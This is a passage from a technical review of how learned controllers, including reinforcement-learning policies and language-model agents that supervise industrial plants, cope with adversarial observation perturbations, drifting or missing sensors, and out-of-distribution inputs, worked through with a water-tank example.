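*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers the most harmful measurement error within a given limit, rather than a typical fault. It formalises this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In state s, an adversary picks a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its command based on ν(s), but the plant evolves from the true state s. In most of the paper's experiments, B(s) contains every state whose standardised readings each differ from their true values by at most ε.

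For a fixed policy, one can in principle calculate the worst result any such adversary can cause. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may not be one, because a policy that does better from one starting state may have to do worse from another. They also show that a randomized policy can outperform every deterministic one. In their three-state example, the policy that is best with true readings earns no reward under attack, while a randomized policy still earns some.

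They do obtain a limit on the damage. With V(s) for the expected total reward from state s with true readings, and Ṽ(s) for the same under the worst adversary,

largest V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × largest D(π(s), π(ŝ)), for ŝ in B(s)

where D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the policy's probabilities for its commands differ between the two inputs. The constant is α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward in one step, and γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no policy can collect more than 100 in total. The formula therefore says something useful only if D stays below about 0.005. Its practical value is as a guide to training: make the command change as little as possible within B(s). Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for the largest such change, which amounts to reducing the policy's local sensitivity.

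They tested this on simulated jointed figures. On Hopper, with ε = 0.075 and the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the scores were:

| Training | True readings | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| PPO with attacks in half the training steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| PPO with the penalty, first version | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
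| PPO with the penalty, second version | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |

Simply attacking the policy during training ruined it. The penalty nearly doubled the score under the strongest attack, though the score was still far below that with true readings. The penalty did little harm when the readings were true. On Walker2d, one version scored 4,487 against 4,620 for ordinary PPO, and on Humanoid both versions beat ordinary PPO. However, these values of ε are small. A policy trained to give nearly the same command at 57 and 60 °C would be slow to correct a real 3 °C deviation.

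The later paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) changed the method by alternately training the policy and an adversary. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), Xiong, Eappen and colleagues instead clean up suspicious observations, and they report comparable robustness without exposing the policy to attacks in training.

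*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker who can access the observation channels and choose each error for its effect on the particular policy. Sensor wear also causes errors, but they are not chosen to exploit the policy. In the Hopper table, random errors within the same limit lowered ordinary PPO's score by 8% and the strongest attack lowered it by 77%, so the worst case greatly overstates the harm from noise.

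Testing against small attacks can understate the harm from other faults, because their errors exceed the attack's limit, ε. For a thermometer whose readings had a standard deviation of 2 degrees in training, ε = 0.075 corresponds to 0.15 degrees, a twentieth of the tank's 3-degree bias. A stuck reading stays within the limit only until the true temperature has moved 0.15 degrees away from it. Drift also breaks the assumption that the adversary's rule stays the same over time. Robustness to small attacks is weak evidence that a policy can cope with a failing thermometer.

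### What tests on process plants cover

Few studies of learned process controllers inject sensor faults. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated chemical processes with nonlinear behaviour, disturbances and constraints, and a comparison with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead. The 2024 design with the PID layer was tested with set-point changes and disturbances that it could not observe. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers disturbances in a stirred-tank reactor and differences between the model and the real process. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), also on a stirred tank, gives its controllers the full state without added measurement noise. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a language-model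 benchmark on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant, with measurement noise but no injected sensor faults.

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reliability as one of three marks of a good controller. It uses the word to mean that training consistently reaches a good policy, without severe oscillation or too much dependence on its random starting point. A policy can meet that standard and still fail when a sensor gets stuck, so claims of reliability in such studies need a closer look.

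Disturbance tests are a poor substitute for sensor tests. A controller should respond quickly when cold water enters a tank and the thermometer shows the drop, but the same quick response heats the water beyond its target if the thermometer starts to read low. Controllers that do well on disturbance tests may therefore be more likely to do badly on sensor tests.

Researchers test noise more often than any other sensor problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared four learned controllers with LQI, a conventional method that calculates the best linear feedback from a known model and adds an integral term. The plant was a linear model of a stirred-tank reactor that at first responds in the wrong direction. A disturbance of 0.20 arrived after 15 seconds, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 after 20 seconds. All five controllers stayed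 stable. TD-MPC2, which had reacted fastest and overshot by 34.5% in the test without noise, varied most once the noise began. This is consistent with the steep policy in the tank, but faster controllers weren't always more sensitive to noise. TD3, another learned controller, held the output more tightly than the slower LQI.

The same comparison reports each controller's gain margin, which is relevant to a sensor with the wrong gain. The gain margin is how much the loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. Agyei and colleagues define it in decibels, so their values of 40 for LQI and 1.83 to 2.51 for the learned controllers correspond to factors of 100 and 1.2 to 1.3. In a linear loop, a sensor that exaggerates every deviation by a third raises the loop's gain by a third. On these figures, that would bring the learned controller with the largest margin to the edge of instability.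 For a neural network, though, the margin describes only the behaviour near one operating point, and the reactor tests did not include this kind of sensor fault.

Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020) report a much larger advantage for reinforcement learning in *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*. They simulated an aircraft fuel system with six tanks, one of which might leak, and the controller opened and closed valves to keep the load balanced. Every fuel level reading had random error proportional to the level. When the error's standard deviation was 5% and both controllers could try only half of the available actions, the largest imbalance averaged 75 with reinforcement learning and 148 with model predictive control.

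However, the baseline was weak. The MPC looked only one step ahead and used each noisy reading unfiltered. The learned controller used many earlier measurements, so their random errors partly cancelled. A Kalman filter in front of the MPC would have given it some of the same benefit. The study also tested only noisy sensors, not faulty ones, because the injected fault was the leak.

Persistent bias has had even less attention. Amna and colleagues write in *MPC–Reinforcement Learning Framework for Furnace Temperature Control* (2026) that nobody had studied this problem for furnace temperature control before. Tests on real equipment have also been narrow in scope. According to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), most reinforcement learning studies on physical systems either tuned PID controllers or involved few measurements and commands.

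### Training with sensors missing

The best-documented sensor-failure experiment on a large physical plant comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber, and a controller adjusts the coils to keep the plasma in the right shape. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the DIII-D tokamak, with 114 magnetic measurements as input. In each simulated training run, every sensor had a 30% chance of being absent throughout. The software replaced each absent sensor's value with the running average and gave no indication of which values were real.

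The team switched off the 33 sensors that were out of service at DIII-D and had each policy form 120 plasma shapes in simulation. The average error in the position of the plasma's edge was 4.1 cm. A policy trained for exactly these 33 failures averaged 3.4 cm, and one trained with only 10% of sensors missing averaged 5.4 cm. Training with 50% missing lowered the average error slightly, from 4.1 to 3.9 cm, but on some shapes the policy lost the intended plasma configuration altogether.

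Other runs by the same team make it harder to say how much the random masking contributed. To compare parts of the design, they trained versions without masking and tested them with the same 33 sensors missing. Of these, the complete design still achieved 4.0 cm. The team appears to have trained each version only once, so a difference of a centimetre may be partly luck.

The policy also steered real plasmas, with average shape errors of 2.6 to 3.4 cm. In a separate simulator, the conventional controller was more accurate on all three comparable tasks. On one of them, its error was 1.87 cm and the policy's was 4.50 cm. Sorokin and colleagues see the learned policy's advantage as its ability to tolerate missing sensors, but their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the conventional controller loses when the same sensors fail. They leave testing a sensor that fails during a run to future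 work.

Controllers need specific training to handle intermittent faults. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated road sensors that failed about 16% of the time, in bursts averaging 20 time steps. Controllers trained without failures were very unreliable, while those trained with them performed fairly well. The test would have been easier if sensors had failed independently at each step, because a good reading would usually have followed within a step or two.

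Another option is to keep learning after the fault. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a shifted sensor reading left walking robots unable to move. Updating the networks at every step restored two of three policies, those trained with 50% and 70% observation masking, to near their original performance.

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* also proposes further training on data from the real process. A faulty sensor could then distort the reward. If the tank's policy earns its reward for a reading of 60 °C and the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, further training would reward it for keeping the water at 63 °C.

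### Rebuilding a lost signal

Fault-tolerant control takes a different route and calculates the missing quantity from other sensors. If the tank heats a steady flow of water, and heat loss is small, its temperature is

T = inflow temperature + heater power / (4.18 × flow)

with power in kilowatts and flow in litres per second. With water entering at 10 °C, a flow of 0.5 litres per second and a heater running at 104.5 kW, the result is 60 °C. The controller can use this value as if it came from the thermometer. While conditions change, it needs a model that also keeps track of the heat stored in the tank. Such a model, corrected continually by whatever sensors still work, is called an observer, and the Kalman filter is one example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Distributed Parameter Systems*, base their remedy for sensor drift on an adaptive observer.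 Learned predictors can do the same job, and one design for building ventilation lets a second component choose between the predicted and the measured temperature.

How long a learned prediction stays useful depends on which sensors are missing and how long the outage lasts. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) removed recent readings from a learned simulator's input. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2%. The longest outage, with several sensors missing, raised the ammonium error by 6.3% and the nitrate error by 9.6%. The simulator advises operators and does not control the plant, so its errors did not feed back into later commands.

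An explicit estimate also gives engineers a place to correct known sensor errors. On the real tokamak, the learned policy misplaced one key point of the plasma boundary by 6.9 cm in one shot, compared with 2.8 cm in the separate simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings may have a constant offset. The conventional system's reconstruction software has a calibration that corrects such an offset, but the learned policy uses the raw readings.

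The rebuilt value contains the errors of the sensors used to calculate it. If the tank's flow meter reads 5% high, the formula gives 57.6 °C instead of 60 °C. That error is tolerable when the thermometer has failed and there is no other value to use. But if the thermometer is still giving readings, a 2.4-degree disagreement could mean a fault in either instrument. A controller that always uses the calculated value would replace a good reading with a bad one whenever the flow meter was at fault.

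## Why a controller keeps issuing normal commands on abnormal data

If a thermometer's reading differs from a calculated temperature by 2.4 degrees, an engineer has a reason to check both. But many control loops have only one thermometer. In those loops, the controller's corrections can remove the clearest sign that the thermometer is wrong.

### The drifting thermometer

An uninsulated 100-litre water tank with a set-point of 60 °C stands in a room at 20 °C. It loses 10 W for every degree the water is above room temperature, so staying at 60 °C takes 400 W, half of what its 800 W heater can deliver. The thermometer then starts to drift, reading a further 0.1 °C too low every hour. As with a constant bias, the controller keeps the reading at 60 °C, but to do so it now has to heat the water slightly more each hour.

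| Hours of drift | Reading | True temperature | Heater power | Share of full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 °C | 60 °C | 400 W | 50% |
| 10 | 60 °C | 61 °C | 410 W | 51% |
| 25 | 60 °C | 62.5 °C | 425 W | 53% |
| 50 | 60 °C | 65 °C | 450 W | 56% |

After 50 hours the water is 45 degrees warmer than the room instead of 40, so the heater needs 12.5% more power. (Warming the water by 0.1 °C an hour takes about another 12 W, which the table leaves out.)

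Suppose one alarm sounds when the reading leaves the range from 55 to 65 °C, and another when the heater runs above 90% of full power. The first never sounds, because the reading doesn't change. The second sounds after 320 hours, when the heater reaches 720 W and the water is at 92 °C. Lowering its limit to 55% would make it sound at hour 40, but it would then also sound whenever the room cooled by 4 °C.

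The same thing happens in electrolysers, which split water with an electric current. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) points out that if the controller does not account for a sensor fault, the measured current settles at the set-point but the true current does not. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states more generally that feedback weakens the visible effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect.

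When a fault doesn't show in the sensor reading, it usually shows in another signal. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) cites an earlier simulation of a building in which a room thermometer had a bias of 2 °C. The temperature reading looked normal, and the anomaly appeared in the position of the cooling valve. In the tank, it appears as a rise in heater power of 1 W an hour.

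A plain PID loop would produce every number in the table. With a learned controller, a fault can stay hidden in additional ways, and the evidence for these varies a lot.

### A command at every step

A policy returns a command for any input of the right size. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, observe that a network performs the same operation on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, and that its output is just as fluent. The network has no output that means "I do not know" unless its designers add one.

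A robot arm can repeat its usual movement even when the scene or the instruction no longer calls for it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard benchmark, but almost always failed when objects were in new positions or the task changed slightly. The paper gives the unchanged movements as examples and doesn't report how often they occurred.

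*LA4VLA* (2026) got a different result when it removed all of a robot policy's images. The planned movements scattered, and the instructions to move up and to move down no longer gave clearly different paths. The results probably differ because the arm in the salad-dressing test still had a mostly familiar scene in view. If so, a complete loss of data may be easier to notice than a partial problem, such as the missing bottle or a thermometer that reads slightly low.

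Designers can make a policy's commands reflect its uncertainty. *XQCfD* (2026) describes a policy whose commands become uniformly random in unfamiliar states, which helps it explore during training. In the tank, that policy would still command the heater, but at a random power between 0 and 800 W. A policy could also issue no command when the data shift, but Lee and Lin, in *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that abstaining at every shift is overly conservative and leads to inaction. A heater that receives no command still affects the water, so abstaining helps only if another controller can take over.

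### Commands that cannot leave their range

Many policies end with a function that squeezes the result into the permitted range. With z for the network's raw output, the tank's policy might use

heater power = 400 + 400 × tanh(z) watts

where tanh runs from −1 to 1. A raw output of 2 gives 786 W and a raw output of 50 gives 800 W. The second might be wildly unlike anything in training, but the two commands differ by less than 2%. *XQCfD* bounds its commands with tanh as well, following the SAC algorithm.

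Other designs clip commands to a permitted range. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) let a policy adjust a thermostat's set-point in steps and clip the result to a safe comfort range. This is sensible because it limits the harm from a bad command, but it also means that an alarm for set-points outside that range can never sound. To get a warning, an engineer would have to record the value before clipping.

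The arithmetic implies that clipping can hide a failure, but Boitel and Zhang did not measure how often it does. Clipping also doesn't occur in the case of the drifting thermometer, because the heater never comes close to either limit.

### Inputs that arrive already cleaned

The software between the sensor and the policy often cleans the data. Suppose it rejects any reading above 100 °C or more than 5 degrees from the last one, and repeats the last good value instead. If a damaged cable then produces readings of 400 °C, the fault is obvious in the raw record, but the policy receives the last good value, 60.0 °C, for hours and commands 400 W. An alarm that uses the cleaned data also misses the fault. Drift passes through the same software unchanged because successive readings differ by far less than 5 degrees.

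In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) measured how cleaning sensor data affects a controller's decisions. He simulated 20 building zones for 30 days, with noise, drift and gaps in the carbon dioxide readings. The controller was a simple rule, not a learned policy, that increased ventilation when the reading reached 1,000 parts per million. He compared its decisions with those the same rule made using the true concentration. With uncleaned readings, the decisions differed 2.59% of the time. Taking the median of the last three readings raised this to 6.31%, because the median lagged behind real changes. Rejecting sudden jumps and impossible values made almost no difference.

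The effect on the air was tiny, with concentrations above the limit 41.3% of the time using true readings and 41.2% using the median. The simulation shows that cleaning can worsen decisions without noticeably worsening conditions in the building. It did not test the part of the argument that says cleaning keeps operators from noticing faults.

Designers can instead mark missing data in the policy's input. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) marks each lost camera view as missing and excludes it from the network's calculation, and training includes both brief and lasting interruptions. Sorokin and colleagues gave their tokamak policy no such marker, but staff inspected the sensors before each plasma shot and kept the same list of excluded sensors throughout the shot, so they knew which values were substitutes. Neither approach helps with a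 fault that nobody has recognised, such as slow drift.

### Faults that training never contained

If every thermometer in the simulator is perfect, a policy gains no reward by reacting to signs of a broken one. It may even lose reward, because a sign such as high heater power can also come from a cold night, which calls for no special response. Training therefore does little to determine how the policy reacts to faults.

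*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows that policies with the same training reward can perform differently under conditions that training did not include. The experiment started with a policy trained to follow a plume to its source and searched for others with the same reward. In tests under such conditions, the original policy failed in every run with a thin plume and every run with noisy wind. One alternative succeeded in some of those runs, and its success rate was more than double the original's when the wind turned by 45 degrees.

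Varying the simulator prepares a controller only for the conditions the designer varies. Boitel and Zhang trained their heating policy on randomly generated buildings, changing 25 parameters that describe the building's shell and internal mass, the heat pump and the PID loop settings, but not sensor faults. In a simulated zone with unfamiliar thermal behaviour, the policy's combined penalty for energy use, discomfort and overuse of the heating equipment was 51% lower than that of a policy trained on a single fixed zone. This is good evidence that it copes with new buildings, but it was not a test of faulty thermometers. *Physical AI* (2026) argues more generally that randomising unrelated parameters cannot show that a known failure has been fixed. It adds that a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, whereas a new kind of object may justify more training. It provides no measurements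 for either point.

Varying sensor placement during training helped in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026). A flow-control policy trained on one arrangement of sensors did worse when the sensors moved slightly, but a policy trained on many arrangements could handle such shifts without retraining.

Driving models trained on recordings have a related weakness, because they can often predict the next few seconds from the car's own recent speed and direction. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that removing the perception input leaves scores on a common driving benchmark almost unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) warns, based on such results, that a model may learn to bypass the camera. Such a model could keep steering smoothly with a dirty lens, which is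 why the US inquiry into Tesla's camera-degradation warnings matters. However, the benchmark compares planned paths with recorded ones, so the finding does not show how a car would behave once its own steering affected what happened next.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network has to extrapolate when an input lies far outside its training data. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the curve y = x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them beyond that range. ReLU units, which many networks use, make the output a chain of straight pieces, and past x = 3 the network extends the last piece. If that piece matches the curve's slope at x = 3, the network predicts 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with sigmoid units, which level off, flattened out near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, which are common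 in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

These outputs do not show when an input lies outside the training data. Rocha and colleagues cite an earlier result by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers, which assign inputs to categories and give a confidence for each answer, can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data. A common safeguard is to compare several separately trained networks, on the assumption that their outputs will differ on unfamiliar inputs. But on one artificial test function, Rocha and colleagues found that such groups were confidently wrong far from the training data.

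The pattern isn't universal. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks that take images or text as input, using eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that constant is usually an uncertain answer. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that its fixed terms dominate the result. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to cause wrong predictions.

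Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the kind of network. Outputs tend to become extreme when the network has few inputs and nothing limits its output, and to settle on a constant when it has many inputs or internal scaling. In the tank, tanh would turn an extreme output into a command near 0 or 800 W, which an operator would probably notice. A policy that settled on the average training command would order about 400 W regardless of the water's state. Rocha and colleagues consider this case more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middle value arouses less suspicion. The argument is convincing, but neither team tested a controller.

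Kang and colleagues suggest using this tendency by making the default answer a cautious one. They trained classifiers with a score of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess scores −3.5 on average, so a classifier with no information does best to abstain. As inputs became stranger, the networks moved towards abstaining. To use this approach, a process controller would need a default command that is safe in every state of the plant, which many plants don't have.

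The drifting thermometer escapes this remedy too. Its reading of 60 °C is the most familiar value the policy ever receives.

### New combinations of ordinary inputs

Boundary conditions are the outside circumstances that act on a plant, such as the temperature of the water flowing in or the amount of hot water people draw. They can be out of distribution together when each of them is perfectly ordinary. Suppose a factory heats a stream of water to 60 °C, and demand is low in winter and high in summer. The network's training data come from the first two rows of this table, and the third is new:

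| | Inflow temperature | Flow | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 5 °C | 0.1 litres/s | 23 kW |
| Summer | 20 °C | 0.2 litres/s | 33 kW |
| A large order in winter | 5 °C | 0.2 litres/s | 46 kW |

The required power is 4.18 × flow × (60 − inflow temperature). In the training data, a flow of 0.1 always went with 23 kW and a flow of 0.2 with 33 kW, so a network can fit the data perfectly using the flow alone. It can fit them just as well using the inflow temperature alone. In the new situation, a network that uses the flow commands 33 kW, and the water leaves at 45 °C. A network that uses the inflow temperature commands 23 kW, and the water leaves at 32.5 °C. Operators have seen both commands for months. If the policy also receives the outgoing temperature, it may correct the power, but only after water that is too cold has left the heater.

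Limits on individual signals cannot catch this. An inflow of 5 °C is within its usual range of 5 to 20 °C, and a flow of 0.2 is within its range of 0.1 to 0.2. On a graph of flow against inflow temperature, these limits form a rectangle. The training data sit at two opposite corners, and the large winter order is at a third. With ten signals that can each be low or high, there are 1,024 corners, and a year of operation may cover only a few dozen of them. Limits do work when a single input leaves its range, as passenger demand does in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where it is higher than anything in training.

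Zhou and colleagues found a failure similar to the winter order in a robot. Their model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks. *Neural-ESO* (2026) gives a physical example with a flying vehicle whose controller used a network trained on ordinary landings. The researchers placed a slope near the landing spot, expecting it to change the airflow close to the ground. With the same network, the vehicle swung more and settled further from its target. This could have happened even if the height and speed readings were normal.

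The drifting thermometer also produces a new combination of individually normal values. A reading of 60 °C and a room temperature of 20 °C are both normal, and so is a heater power of 450 W on a cold day. The three could not occur together while the thermometer was right, because a 40-degree difference took 400 W. A check has to compare the signals with each other to detect this.

Chahine and Noura tested such checks on a year of simulated data from two kinds of building equipment, with constant offsets of 2 and 4 °C in one thermometer. They scored each check by how well it separated faulty periods from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Predicting each temperature from the other signals scored 1.0 on a room heating and cooling unit. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that flags departures from the usual pattern among signals, scored between 0.63 and 0.90.

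Drift is harder to detect than a constant offset. In *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), ordinary PCA flagged 111 of 1,032 readings during a 2.5 °C drift over two days, and gave a clear warning only in the last tenth of that time. A version that also used knowledge of the equipment gave a clear warning on the first day.

Finding an odd combination doesn't identify its cause. A draught that carried more heat away from the tank would also raise the power to 450 W, with the thermometer correctly reading 60 °C.

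### When carrying on is the right response

Conventional controllers also issue a command at every step, whatever the data. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulated a gradual shift in the relation between measurements and the plant's true state. Ordinary model predictive control relied on the resulting biased estimate and kept missing its target. A robust version, designed to allow for disturbances, still found plans that met its constraints but could not remove the bias.

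A steady command isn't always a mistake. If the tank's thermometer drops out for ten minutes and the heater stays at 400 W, the water temperature hardly changes. Even if the room cooled by 5 °C when the dropout began, the water would lose less than 0.1 °C. If the missing readings were recorded as zero instead, the controller would switch to full power and warm the water by more than half a degree. But if the dropout lasted a whole day in the colder room, holding the command would leave the water more than 4 °C too cold, with no alarm.

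Saad Saoud's building simulation supports keeping the previous action when readings are briefly missing. With 20% of readings missing at random, the decisions of a controller that did this differed from those of a perfectly informed one 3.9% of the time, but the air was above the limit for almost exactly the same share of time under both. Many of the wrong decisions cancelled out, and the air responded too slowly for a brief one to matter. However, the simulated drift went up and down at random, and he warns that a persistent bias could do more damage because it can systematically push readings across the threshold.

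Policies trained with faults can sometimes adapt instead of continuing to issue normal commands. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained policies for vehicles whose thrusters lost power. During training, the critic received the exact state of each thruster. The policy learned to cope with the faults without this information or any sensor that reported them. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* comes closest to the drifting thermometer, because it added a steadily growing error to two readings of a simulated running figure. The figure ran significantly further before collapsing if the policy's networks kept learning. However, a fault may be harder to notice in an overheated tank than in a running figure that collapses.

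*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained a version of SAC with random faults in the actuators, physics and surroundings. This version did better than ordinary SAC on average across those conditions, but worse under some faults.

A policy could detect the tank's sensor drift without remembering 50 hours of data if it had learned that the tank loses 10 W per degree, because the readings at hour 50 imply 11.25 W. But if the policy had been trained on many different tanks, as Boitel and Zhang trained theirs on many buildings, those readings would also fit a tank that loses heat a little faster than most, and the policy could adapt smoothly to the wrong cause. Boitel and Zhang did not test this, but training on varied plants could make a drifting sensor harder to detect unless the training also includes drifting sensors.

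## Language models supervising a plant

A language model supervising the tank's PID loop could receive the heater power, room temperature and maintenance log along with the thermometer reading. Together, these contain enough information to reveal the drift. However, none of the models in a Swedish trial identified a similar fault.

### Where the agent sits

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that ordinary software calls repeatedly and supplies with data and tools, which are programs it can ask to run. In the design of Vyas and colleagues, the agent proposes set-points or operating modes and the PID loops do the rest. In each round, software first builds a prompt

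p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

from the plant's state x, the fault report f, the relevant part R of a store of plant knowledge K, and the reasons h why earlier proposals failed. The model then generates a proposal â, and a separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects it:

z = V(x, â, K, M)

Here M is a model of the plant. Only an accepted proposal reaches the plant. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to h and prompts the language model again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

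The knowledge store covers piping diagrams, operating limits, maintenance records and interlocks, which are rules that block dangerous combinations of commands. *From Detection to Action*, by the same researchers, stores this knowledge as a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that might record, for example, which valve feeds a reactor's cooling jacket. Prepared queries retrieve the facts relevant to the current fault. In the reactor experiments, the agent that chose set-points received about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run and returned two or three hundred.

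How often the agent acts depends on the plant. In a batch process, the software called the agent at every change of step. In the reactor, the software usually called it once per run, after a monitoring program had reported a fault.

Vyas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validator. A symbolic validator checks the proposed action against rules, for example that the named valve exists and that the plant allows the change of mode. This takes almost no time, but it would accept a reactor temperature that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's state into a simulator, applies the action and checks the outcome. This takes longer, so there is time for fewer attempts.

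Both kinds depend on x. If a humidity reading in x is wrong, the simulation starts from the wrong state and may approve an action that harms the real plant. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that sensor noise or an inaccurate plant model would require a validator that allows for uncertainty.

### Who approves the action

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises. *Agentic workflows for simulation-driven decision support*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes an agent that searches operating documents and runs simulations to help operators decide.

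Human approval is also the norm for changes to industrial communication networks in Finland. In ETN's trade-press report *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania says he knows of no Finnish site where AI changes the network without human approval. He wants the AI to explain each change and to present, in advance, a plan for reversing it. Reversal would be harder to plan for in a process plant, because restoring a set-point does not recover a batch that the change has already ruined.

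*From Detection to Action* leaves approval to the validator, with no person involved. By contrast, on 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced commercial agents that would recommend or start corrective actions while staff kept control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*.

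Most industrial agents are still at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows, according to *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts agents into five levels of capability. At the second level, an agent completes well-defined tasks alone, including routine fault diagnosis, and a person steps in when something unexpected happens. This arrangement fails if a sensor drifts and neither the agent nor the person notices.

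Approval doesn't guarantee that the action takes effect, either. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that successfully saves a design file, but the dimension it was supposed to change stays the same. In a plant, the control system might likewise confirm a new valve position while the valve is stuck. The agent would have to check a measurement to detect the failure, and that measurement could be wrong too.

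### The kiln trial at RISE

A timber kiln dries sawn boards with warm air. If the air is too dry, the boards lose water faster from their surface than from their core, and the surface can crack. If the humidity sensor's readings gradually drift too high, a controller that keeps the reading constant will make the air increasingly dry.

In November 2026, the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported a trial at the research institute RISE of AI agents in a simulated sawmill. The agents had to monitor a kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor slowly began to give wrong values. None of the tested models identified the fault. The wrong values led to timber damage in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

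RISE does not appear to have published its own account. The magazine's article leaves out the names of the models, the number of runs, the size, speed and direction of the drift, and the data the agents could see. It also leaves out whether the agents' instructions mentioned faulty sensors, and how an operator or a conventional detection method would have performed.

What the failure shows depends mostly on which signals the agents had. If the humidity reading was the only one that depended on the air's humidity, nobody could have identified the drift from the data. If the agents also had the weight of the timber or the flow of air through the vents, they missed available evidence. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent is exactly as good as what its tools let it see, which suggests that he attributes at least part of the failure to missing information.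 Without knowing which signals the agents had, we can conclude from the trial only that giving an agent the job of diagnosing faults does not ensure that it will catch a drifting sensor.

The trial is also early work. It is part of OTTO, a project coordinated by RISE that runs from April 2026 to April 2029 with 11.8 million kronor of public funding, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026). The project's work packages include describing industrial data more fully and running AI close to the process.

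### Recovering from a reported fault

*From Detection to Action* reports far better results. Its software divides an operator's work into six roles, but the language model performs only two of them in the experiments. The cycle runs as follows:

1. A monitoring program compares the plant's signals with their normal ranges and reports the type of fault.
2. The language model plans a route from the faulty state to a safe operating state.
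3. A second call to the model turns the plan into commands, such as which pumps to run or which set-points to change.
4. A simulator applies the commands to a model of the plant that has the same fault.
5. The validator checks the result against the interlocks, the operating limits and a maximum recovery time.
6. If the validator accepts the result, the plant carries out the commands. If it does not, another program tells the language model what went wrong and asks for a new proposal.

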